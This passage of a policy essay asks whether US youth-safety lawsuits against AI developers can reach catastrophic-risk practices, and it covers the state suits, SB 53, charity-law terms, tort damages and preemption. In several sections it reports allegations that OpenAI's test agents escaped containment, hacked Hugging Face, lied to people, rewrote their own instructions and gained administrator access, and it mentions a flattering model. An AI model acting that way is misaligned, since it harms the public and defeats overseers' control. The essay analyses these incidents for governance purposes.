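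Large penalties can also strengthen the richest developers. A $50 million age-checking system equals 0.14% of OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. Google and Character.AI settled with the same families in January 2026, and only Character.AI was bankrupt by October.

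## Can these lawsuits reach practices that bear on catastrophic risk?

Lawsuits over harm to minors can reach how a developer tests and releases the models that minors use, but they barely affect security, containment or the internal use of unreleased models. State attorneys general have gone further by other means. In October 2026, eight states added allegations about hacking agents to their child-safety complaints, and California sued OpenAI in November over its internal tests. A year earlier, California and Delaware had used charity law to strengthen OpenAI's safety oversight.

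### Which practices does a youth case reach?

The table covers claims that depend on harm to minors or on false promises about their safety. It leaves out other claims a state makes in the same complaint.

| Practice | Reach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions to release | Direct, for models that minors use | The release exposed the child to the chatbot |
| Capability testing | Indirect | Tests for self-harm and for weapons knowledge feed into the same launch review |
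| Power to halt | Indirect | Executives may have to testify about who could delay the launch |
| Security of model weights | None | A theft would not change what the chatbot told the child |
| Containment | None | Models that escape during testing have no young users |
| Internal use | None | Only the company's staff use these models |

Plaintiffs can use a negligence claim to challenge a model's release directly, and a court could attach conditions to later releases. Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models. But the expert would probably have to focus on the harms that Texas proves, and so might still approve a model that was safe for teenagers but could help design a pathogen.

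In its design-defect claim, Florida argues that OpenAI and Sam Altman knew ChatGPT could cause harm, including by their own account human extinction, and that these dangers outweigh its benefits. The extinction argument probably won't get far, because a defect has to cause an injury, and the risk of extinction has not injured anyone in Florida. The state also proposes, as an alternative design, that OpenAI should have kept the safety research teams it dissolved. A court may find that a team is not part of a product, although evidence that OpenAI dissolved the teams could help prove negligence.

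When plaintiffs ask who made the final decision to launch a model, they also raise the question of who had the power to halt it. Florida alleges that in December 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved certain features of GPT-4, some of which it had not approved. It also alleges that in 2023 he cited legal advice that a model needed no safety review, and that the company's general counsel was "confused" about where he got that impression. Florida took these accounts from journalism. If sworn testimony confirmed them, they would be as worrying for tests of weapons knowledge as for tests of conversations with teenagers.

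### The GPT-4o launch

Youth cases could still affect catastrophic risk because the same people work on both kinds of safety under the same deadlines. Adam Raine's parents and Florida both allege that OpenAI rushed the safety tests for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week. Florida also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests new models for catastrophic risks, allegedly had to meet the same deadline. Florida says the team later admitted that the process had been "squeezed", and quotes an employee who said the company planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI told the Washington Post in 2024 that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

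If a jury decided that one week was too short to test for self-harm, OpenAI would have a reason to allow more time before later launches, and the preparedness team could use that time too. But a company could give psychologists eight weeks with a new model and start the biological-weapons tests only in the last week. That would correct the failure the family proved but leave the biological-weapons tests rushed. A settlement could prevent this by setting a minimum period for the whole review.

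Two changes at OpenAI show that safeguards for ordinary users may or may not bear on catastrophic risk. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in spring 2025, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. That rule came from a failure with ordinary users, but it could also stop the launch of a much more dangerous model. The Raines had not yet sued, so their case did not cause the change. In October 2025, two months after they sued, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. The lawsuit may well have contributed to this change, but the added tests don't measure dangerous capabilities.

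### The states' claims about hacking agents

The October complaints describe AI agents that hacked into companies, lied to people and wrote themselves new instructions. One complaint calls them "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune. Idaho says the public now faces "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" because of OpenAI's reckless behaviour.

The states connect these agents to their consumer claims through OpenAI's statements about testing. They say OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit. Florida made almost the same claim in June, before the July attack on Hugging Face. In response to the October suits, OpenAI said it is reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and has found nothing close to the July incident, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular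 chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

The court-ordered safeguards that the eight states want could cover agents, but Idaho's warning about civilization gives a judge no specific measure to order. Fifteen attorneys general had made a more specific request in August, in a letter telling OpenAI to preserve its records, which the Iowa Attorney General published. They asked OpenAI to "immediately cease and desist" from internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking, until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Eight of those 15 states are among the eleven now suing OpenAI over harm to minors, so the two efforts involve many of the same officials.

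The tests the states wanted to stop are capability tests, which a developer uses to learn how dangerous a model is before anyone else can use it. A company that abandoned them would avoid one kind of accident but know less about the models it releases. The states' demand allowed safer tests, and a court order should too.

California's November 16 suit against OpenAI is not a youth case, but it shows how states might use consumer-protection law to challenge a developer's research practices. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during experiments and that, before the Hugging Face attack, it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. In another incident, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Other developers may have similar weaknesses. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer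 hacking spree* (2026) cites testimony to Congress from evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They said many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them.

California uses two claims against OpenAI. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled its users and the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments. The second is a nuisance claim, which does not require the state to show that a customer was misled. If unsafe experiments threaten everyone who uses the internet, a court could find that they interfere with a public right, even though no consumer has used the models involved.

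The state wants the court to end the nuisance, order restoration or disgorgement, and impose a $2,500 penalty for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). An order about how OpenAI contains its models would matter much more than the penalties, which could be tiny. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 times that OpenAI admits it lost control of agents, the penalties would total about $200,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, they would total $44 million, or 0.13% of OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue.

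OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He replied similarly to the October suits. Neither reply is a defence to a claim that the company broke its own promises.

### Safety frameworks as promises

A developer can deceive the public about catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, and the law now requires it to make many of the statements that a state would test for deception. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The framework must cover testing, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models internally. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027.

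Regulators have treated privacy policies in much the same way. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, 2014) traces how the Federal Trade Commission built its privacy enforcement on cases against companies that broke promises in their published policies, which few customers had read.

Suppose a framework promises that the company will test every model for biological-weapons knowledge before its staff can use the model widely. The company skips the test for one model, and a former employee tells an attorney general. The state needs the framework and the test records, but not a victim. This approach can reach all six practices in the table, including the three that a claim about minors cannot. A youth case could help if its discovery covered the whole launch review and the records showed that a test was skipped.

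A state using an ordinary consumer statute has to connect the framework to consumers. In Florida, for example, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. OpenAI could reply that no parent chose ChatGPT because of a document about model weights. Florida would do better to rely on simpler public claims about testing, or on business customers who do read such documents.

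SB 53 removes this difficulty in California by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, no matter who reads them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Companies usually avoid deception claims by dropping the promise, but SB 53 also prevents this because they cannot drop a framework that the law requires.

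However, a developer can make its framework vague, and one that expects states to use the framework against it has a reason to leave ambiguities in place. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI disagreed, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

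### What charity law obtained from OpenAI

In September 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and Delaware Attorney General Kathleen Jennings wrote to OpenAI about reports of harm to children. According to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*, Bonta's office was already looking into the company's plan to restructure its finances and governance. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta said later that month that he had discussed the Raine case with Altman and was "encouraged" by the response.

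The two states let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025. In return, OpenAI accepted terms that went well beyond children:

- On safety and security, directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit foundation can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if the company's own rules would allow it.
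- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, and can observe the company's board meetings.
- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- OpenAI must continue working to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

These terms directly address release decisions and the power to halt, which youth cases can reach, at best, only for models that minors use. The attorneys general could get these terms because OpenAI began as a charity. A state supervises charitable assets and can sue to stop a charity from diverting them to private owners. OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters in California, so it needed both states not to object.

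OpenAI was also in a hurry. According to Florida's complaint, half of a $40 billion SoftBank investment depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits by early 2026. A long court battle with either state could therefore have put $20 billion at risk, far more than the penalties in any youth case at the time.

The teenagers' deaths gave the attorneys general a concrete reason to insist on safety, but nobody has shown that the terms would have been weaker without the deaths. OpenAI's charitable mission already required it to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and the attorneys general could have demanded safety terms on that basis alone.

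The terms have not kept OpenAI's tests safe. About nine months after the company accepted them, agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face. The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, but the attack came from models under test, one of which OpenAI had not released. Critics had already called the deal too weak. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of over 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta in May 2026 to reopen the deal because of evidence from Elon Musk's trial.

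States can't easily repeat this with other developers, because Google and Meta have always been ordinary companies and Anthropic did not start as a charity. State attorneys general would have to use consumer law against these developers, or wait for a legislature to give them more power.

### Where the law stops

Tort law compensates injuries, and most failures that bear on catastrophic risk do not injure anyone at first. If a developer guards its model weights poorly but no one tries to steal them, no one has an injury to sue over. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people could not claim damages in federal court just because false credit information about them might one day reach a lender. State courts can be more generous, but they usually require an injury too.

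Some private plaintiffs have tried to sue before a disaster happens. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, one explains that "it may be too late if we wait".

Four nonprofits took a similar approach on a larger scale in November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes AI executives' warnings of disaster. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*,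 2026).

The case has close links to youth protection. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, and the groups' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general when states settled with Juul. But under the limit that California voters imposed after the Joe Camel case, the groups must show that they lost money or property. Their best precedent is a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court of California let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. Even if the groups meet that test, a judge may hesitate to freeze an entire industry before any legislature has done so.

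Internal models create another difficulty because they have no customers. MLex (2026) reports that some observers hope consumer-protection laws can curb unsafe model testing, while others think these laws may not fit incidents involving noncommercial products. An attorney general can still challenge what the company told the public about its tests, as California does. If the company had said nothing about them, California would have to rely on its nuisance claim or the broader ban on unfair practices.

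A remedy also has to fit the violation. If a state proves only that OpenAI failed to check the ages of teenagers using ChatGPT, a judge can order age checks but has no basis for ordering the company to protect its model weights better. A settlement can go further if both sides agree, but it may still be narrow. Under Meta's settlement, for example, an auditor examines protections for teenagers but doesn't test the company's AI models.

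Putting several kinds of claim in one complaint carries a risk too. If Iowa released its claims against OpenAI in a settlement as broadly as the states did with Meta, it might trade its claim about agent testing for better parental controls. A state that cares about catastrophic risk should exclude that claim from the release or insist on terms about testing.

No youth-protection lawsuit would have reached OpenAI's decision to pause in autumn 2026, for example. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A family suing over ChatGPT would have had no claim about the incident, because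 the research model had no teenage users and its internet access did not make any promise to parents false.

At the time, attorneys general were pressing OpenAI about containment through their August letter and Alabama's subpoena. This pressure may have made OpenAI more cautious, but it was a response to the hacking, not to harm to children.

### Could damages cover a catastrophe?

Legal scholars have considered how tort law could deter a disaster so large that no company could pay for it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, offers the most developed answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger, even if the developer did not act maliciously. The developer would then have to pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

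In its simplest form, the calculation divides the expected cost of the uninsurable disaster by the chance of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. Suppose a model could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion, and has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a related accident that costs its victims $50 million. The result depends on how likely the disaster was:

| Chance of the disaster | Expected cost | Punitive damages after the accident |
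|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million | $20 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $200 billion |

In the middle row, a developer deciding whether to release the model faces a 1 in 20 chance of paying $2 billion, an expected cost of $100 million. That equals the expected harm to everyone else, so the developer has the right incentive to reduce the risk.

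Estimating the chance of disaster is the hardest part. Experts' estimates could easily differ by as much as those in the table's first and last rows, which would change the damages by a factor of 10,000. Plaintiffs might cite executives' own figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at roughly 25%. But that estimate is for AI as a whole, and a court would need one for a particular model.

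The Constitution is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and the middle row's award is 40 times as large. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused far more harm. A legislature could authorize such awards, but they would still have to satisfy the Constitution.

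Most youth cases would not qualify for Weil's damages, which require the smaller accident to be evidence of the larger danger. A chatbot's encouragement of a teenager's self-harm usually provides little evidence about whether the model can help make a biological weapon. The strongest connection between the two kinds of risk is how models are trained. If a model flatters users because it learned to seek approval at the expense of their interests, a more capable model might deceive its developers for a similar reason. A family would need expert evidence that the same precaution could have reduced both risks. The attack on Hugging Face fits the requirement much better, because agents that escape from a test and hack a real company are direct evidence of what might go wrong on a larger scale.

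*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a report by Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues for the policy research institute RAND, concludes that developers face substantial legal risk under existing law if they take too little care in developing, storing, testing or deploying advanced models. For example, a victim could argue that a developer should have foreseen that its model's weights would be stolen and misused. Negligence law could therefore reach security and containment, but only after an injury, and the researchers warn that it is uncertain how courts would rule.

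A developer that follows the industry's leading safety practices is less exposed to liability under this analysis. This gives safety-minded companies some influence over their competitors. If Anthropic and Google both test a model's hacking abilities in isolated systems, a victim can argue that OpenAI should have done so too. But industry custom doesn't settle whether a developer acted reasonably, and it is harder to prove that a practice is reasonable when no developer has adopted it.

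*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), which Ramakrishnan wrote with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, argues that tort law is useful but cannot replace regulation. A large disaster could exceed any developer's ability to pay, and courts may lack the technical expertise to judge a developer's precautions. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a severe AI incident, which supports the concern about ability to pay.

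Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, is more sceptical of liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes letting developers accept oversight by licensed private bodies in exchange for protection from some lawsuits over users' misuse. This would give companies clearer rules in advance, but it would also weaken the threat of lawsuits, which makes companies careful where the rules are wrong or out of date. The private bodies would therefore have to be very good at setting and updating the rules.

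### Do youth cases distract safety staff?

Youth cases might make catastrophic risk worse if they pull safety staff toward harms that are easier to see. In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding people for a task that is easy to measure can make them neglect one that isn't. Similarly, a company that pays damages only for self-harm could move staff from catastrophic risk to teenage safety, because no one can sue it for failing to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

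OpenAI's history suggests that products are a bigger competitor for those resources. In 2023, the company promised 20% of its computing power to a "superalignment" team for controlling AI systems smarter than people. Florida alleges that the team got only 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, 15 months before the Raines sued. If lawsuits make a company hire more safety staff, the money may come from its product budget rather than from its work on catastrophic risk.

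The same team can also handle both kinds of work. When OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, Altman mentioned both its models' effects on mental health and their growing skill at computer security. If the head of preparedness can delay a launch by warning about harm to teenagers, they may find it easier to delay one over a biological risk.

Lawsuits can also force companies to build systems that are useful for both protecting young people and reducing catastrophic risk. To comply with an audit like Meta's, an AI developer would have to keep old model versions, log failures, record who approved each launch and let an outsider question its engineers. A regulator investigating an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control would want many of the same records. But clinicians who can recognize a teenager in crisis are not qualified to judge whether a model's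 instructions for growing a virus would work, and an audit of ChatGPT would normally leave out models that only staff use.

States could make such an audit more useful by having the auditor check whether the company follows its published safety framework. The auditor would need additional experts, but the company would have trouble arguing that the standard was unclear or unreasonable, since it wrote the framework.

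## Do the lawsuits lead to legislation or take its place?

Lawsuits over harm to minors have helped produce state laws on chatbots, starting with California's, but Congress has not passed one. The tobacco suits contributed to a federal law, but it came more than ten years after the states settled.

One view is that lawsuits lead to legislation, because they expose facts that legislators find hard to ignore and because companies facing different demands in every state come to want one set of rules. The opposing view is that lawsuits take the place of legislation, because a settlement lets officials announce a victory and persuades the public that someone has dealt with the problem, which reduces the pressure for a law. Both can be true of the same industry at different times, since pressure for a law is probably greatest while the cases are still open.

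### How Congress came to regulate cigarettes

In August 1996, the FDA issued rules to restrict the sale and advertising of cigarettes to minors, reasoning that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. The tobacco companies challenged the rules in court. Their June 1997 deal with the states would have settled the dispute by having Congress confirm the FDA's power, but the bill to enact the deal failed in the Senate a year later.

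The Master Settlement Agreement came five months after the bill failed, so it can't have caused that failure, but it did make another bill less likely. In 1997, the tobacco companies had wanted protection from lawsuits badly enough to accept federal regulation and fines tied to youth smoking. Once they had settled with every state, they needed that protection less, so Congress had less to offer them in return for accepting regulation.

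In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Congress had never given the FDA authority over tobacco. The majority reasoned that the agency's statute would require it to ban a device as dangerous as a cigarette, yet Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. After the ruling, only Congress could give the FDA that authority.

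Philip Morris soon began to support a new law. It sold about half the cigarettes in the country and could afford compliance more easily than its rivals. Limits on advertising would also make it harder for smaller brands to take its customers. Competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Even with Philip Morris's support, a version that the Senate passed in 2004 failed in negotiations with the House, and George W. Bush's administration opposed another in 2008. The Tobacco Control Act became law in June 2009, five months after Barack Obama took office.

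The Act covers the cigarette itself, which the states' settlement had not regulated. The FDA can require less nicotine, but it can't require none or ban cigarettes altogether. The best evidence that litigation helped produce the law is that Congress, in the Act's findings, cited Judge Gladys Kessler's 2006 ruling that the companies were still marketing to young people. Congress also preserved product-liability suits under state law. But the FDA did not propose a nicotine limit until January 2025, so legislation was slow to change the product too.

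### When states depend on the defendant

A settlement that pays out over many years can give legislators a reason to protect the company paying it. Philip Morris was making settlement payments to the states when it faced a $12 billion appeal bond in Illinois. To protect those payments, more than thirty attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond, and most state legislatures eventually capped such bonds.

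However, dependence on settlement payments did not stop states from taxing cigarettes. Each state keeps all of its own tax but bears only a small part of the resulting fall in settlement payments. Suppose a state that receives 2% of the payments raises its tax enough to reduce national cigarette sales by 0.1%. If the payments total $8 billion a year, the states together lose about $8 million, of which this state loses only $160,000.

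An attorney general who wanted Meta's contingent payment would still have a reason to sue Meta's competitors after the legislature had acted. A state law that imposed equivalent limits on those competitors could satisfy the settlement's condition about rules, but not its condition about what they must pay.

### State chatbot laws

California's SB 243 fits well with the view that lawsuits lead to legislation. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill three months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, and she campaigned for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, seven weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI.

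The law has applied since January 2026 to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Companies must have and publish a protocol for responding to talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, every three hours they must remind the user to take a break and say that the chatbot is not human. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

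Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees. A family suing under it doesn't have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product, because the statute creates the duty. The family still has to prove that the violation caused the injury, which may be difficult if the company followed a weak protocol. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors using chatbots.

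In June 2026, New York's legislature passed S 9051, which would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and let the attorney general fine violators up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Character.AI and Google had settled with Garcia and other families five months earlier, so those settlements did not end the pressure for laws.

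By August, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that the resulting patchwork of state laws could complicate compliance without protecting children much. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that companies are helping to write the rules and pushing for wording that would exempt some of their key products.

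### Bills in Congress

| Bill | What it would do | Latest major step |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Make developers liable for harm from defective AI systems | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Require age checks and keep minors off companion chatbots | Introduced in both chambers |
| KIDS Act | Among other things, make chatbots tell minors that they are not human, give crisis contacts and suggest a break after three hours | Passed the House, June 29, 2026 |
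| Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), Senate version | Impose a duty of care on online platforms | Cleared a Senate committee, August 5, 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Require parental consent for minors' accounts, and alerts to linked parents about suicidal children | Cleared the same committee that day |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long companies keep memories of their conversations | Cleared the same committee that day |

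The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would settle several questions that families now have to litigate. It defines AI systems as products and counts training and testing as part of their design. It would void terms of use that waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit liability, and courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. Individuals and state attorneys general could sue in federal court, and states could keep stronger protections.

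The bill is also somewhat relevant to catastrophic risk. Its definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could be liable for a dangerous ability it never meant to create, but only after someone had suffered harm. The test for a defective design is also applied to the product as it was when the developer sold or distributed it, so it poorly fits models that only the company's staff use.

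The AI LEAD Act's sponsors, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, give teenagers' deaths as a main reason for the bill. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the day they introduced it, and it has not advanced since, according to wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*, a bill-tracking page. In August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) also still listed the GUARD Act at the introduced stage.

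Bills that set rules for chatbots have done better than the bill that would help families sue. The KIDS Act relies on the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general for enforcement (Bernard, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, 2026). The Youth AI Privacy Act originally let private plaintiffs sue, but senators removed that right in committee (EPIC, *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026). Parents whose children had died attended the committee's session (Liu, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, 2026). Their stories have done more to move legislators to regulate the companies than to make it easier for families like theirs to sue.

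Child safety can also compete with catastrophic risk for legislators' time. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require the most advanced developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Cruz cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By late September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

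It is too early to say whether Meta's August settlement reduced the pressure on Congress. The midterm elections in November would have slowed these bills in any case.

### The fight over preemption

Many AI companies and Republican leaders want federal law to override state AI laws. In 2025, the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Child-safety groups were among the moratorium's opponents, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that until Congress passed a law such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), it should not stop states from protecting people.

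President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. An executive order can't displace state law by itself, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress. The proposal had to leave state child-safety laws alone, but that exemption doesn't stop the task force from challenging them.

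Later proposals would spare different parts of state law:

| Proposal | State law it would displace | State law it would spare |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | Regulation of AI development; penalties on developers for other people's crimes | Generally applicable child-protection laws |
| House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, June 2026 | Some AI laws, including frontier-safety laws, for three years | Laws on the use or deployment of models |
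| Blackburn's talks with the White House, June 2026 | AI laws on subjects that the federal package covers | AI laws on other subjects |
| KIDS Act, House version | At most, weaker laws on the same subjects | More protective laws |
| Senate catastrophic-risk draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Unclear, as the senators had published no text |

Politicians offer the exemption partly because the moratorium failed for lack of support from people who care about child safety. Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* describes combining AI rules with online child safety as a way to attract more votes. But the 260-page House draft has no protections for children, because Obernolte wants to put them in a separate bill, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

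A bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general warned that the KIDS Act could limit their power to enforce stronger protections, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A state can't sue a company under the Act while the Federal Trade Commission has a case pending against that company. A weak federal case could therefore delay a strong state one, although the state could still try to sue under its own statute.

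### What the exemption would do to youth suits

If Congress preempted state rules on AI development but spared child protection, lawsuits over harm to minors would be one of the few tools the states had left. The White House framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon," as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. If Congress enacted the framework, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would probably be preempted, because they regulate how companies develop models.

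A ban on state regulation of AI could also block California's nuisance claim over OpenAI's internal tests. In *Cipollone*, the Supreme Court read a ban on state "requirements" to cover some damages claims as well as statutes, and a court could read this ban the same way. Iowa's claim that OpenAI failed to restrict minors' use of ChatGPT would have a much better chance of surviving. Ordinary deception claims might also survive, since consumer-protection statutes apply to every kind of business, but OpenAI could argue that a state was using such a claim to regulate the company's research.

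An attorney general worried about biological weapons would then have a reason to present them as a danger to children. She might allege that a chatbot would give a 15-year-old instructions for growing a dangerous virus. If she won, the judge could order the company to withhold the instructions from minors, but adults could still get them. The company might also avoid the claim by limiting its chatbot to adults, as Anthropic already does with Claude.

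Federal law might still preempt a claim that is presented as child protection. In 2001, the Supreme Court held that the federal cigarette law preempted Massachusetts's limits on cigarette advertising near schools, even though they were meant to protect young people. That law had no exemption for child protection, so states would have a stronger argument under a law that did. But a judge would still have to decide whether a complaint was really about children, and might reject one that mentioned teenagers only to get around preemption.

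States concerned about catastrophic risk would do better to keep the power to enforce rules written for that risk. The House draft would move the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level but let state attorneys general enforce the new standards, according to a summary from Trahan's office that ArcaMax quotes. That enforcement power could help a state more than a child-safety exemption if the federal standards were as strict as the state laws they replaced.

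### Is it legitimate to regulate by lawsuit?

Critics have long objected that suits like these bypass legislatures. In 2000, Robert Reich, Bill Clinton's former labour secretary, called the government's tobacco and gun cases "faux legislation". Legislators debate bills in public and answer to voters for the result, whereas Meta and the attorneys general negotiated in private, and teenagers, parents and rival companies had no vote on the terms.

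A lawsuit also binds only the companies that lose or settle, which is unfair to a defendant whose competitors do the same thing.

The states' best reply is that legislatures gave them this power, writing consumer-protection statutes broadly so that attorneys general could respond to new kinds of deception. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and a legislature that thinks an attorney general has gone too far can narrow the statute.

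Supporters also argue that someone had to act because Congress had not. The Senate passed KOSA by 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House did not pass it. In 2026, the House passed its own version without the duty of care that many senators consider essential. In late September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on the threats from AI before the midterms.

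A legislature's failure to act doesn't give officials new powers, as the Supreme Court's 2000 ruling against the FDA showed. But attorneys general already have the power to stop deception, and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote suggests that senators did not want to block state action before Congress had passed its own rules. The argument that lawsuits are needed because legislatures haven't acted is weaker for catastrophic risk, because California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about it. A state that sues under one of those laws is enforcing legislation rather than replacing it.

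After the states sued them, OpenAI and Meta both called for the whole industry to follow the same rules, which is what one would expect if lawsuits lead to legislation. But companies can mean very different things by industry-wide rules. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a federal framework that would relieve developers of state AI laws. That June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws and called for a federal transparency standard instead.

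The companies' support would be more convincing if they accepted national rules without demanding protection from lawsuits in return. Philip Morris eventually did this when it backed a 2009 law that left smokers free to sue. An AI developer that supported a federal duty of care on the same terms would face both the new rules and the existing suits, but it would have a much better answer to the charge that it wants uniform rules only to escape state law.
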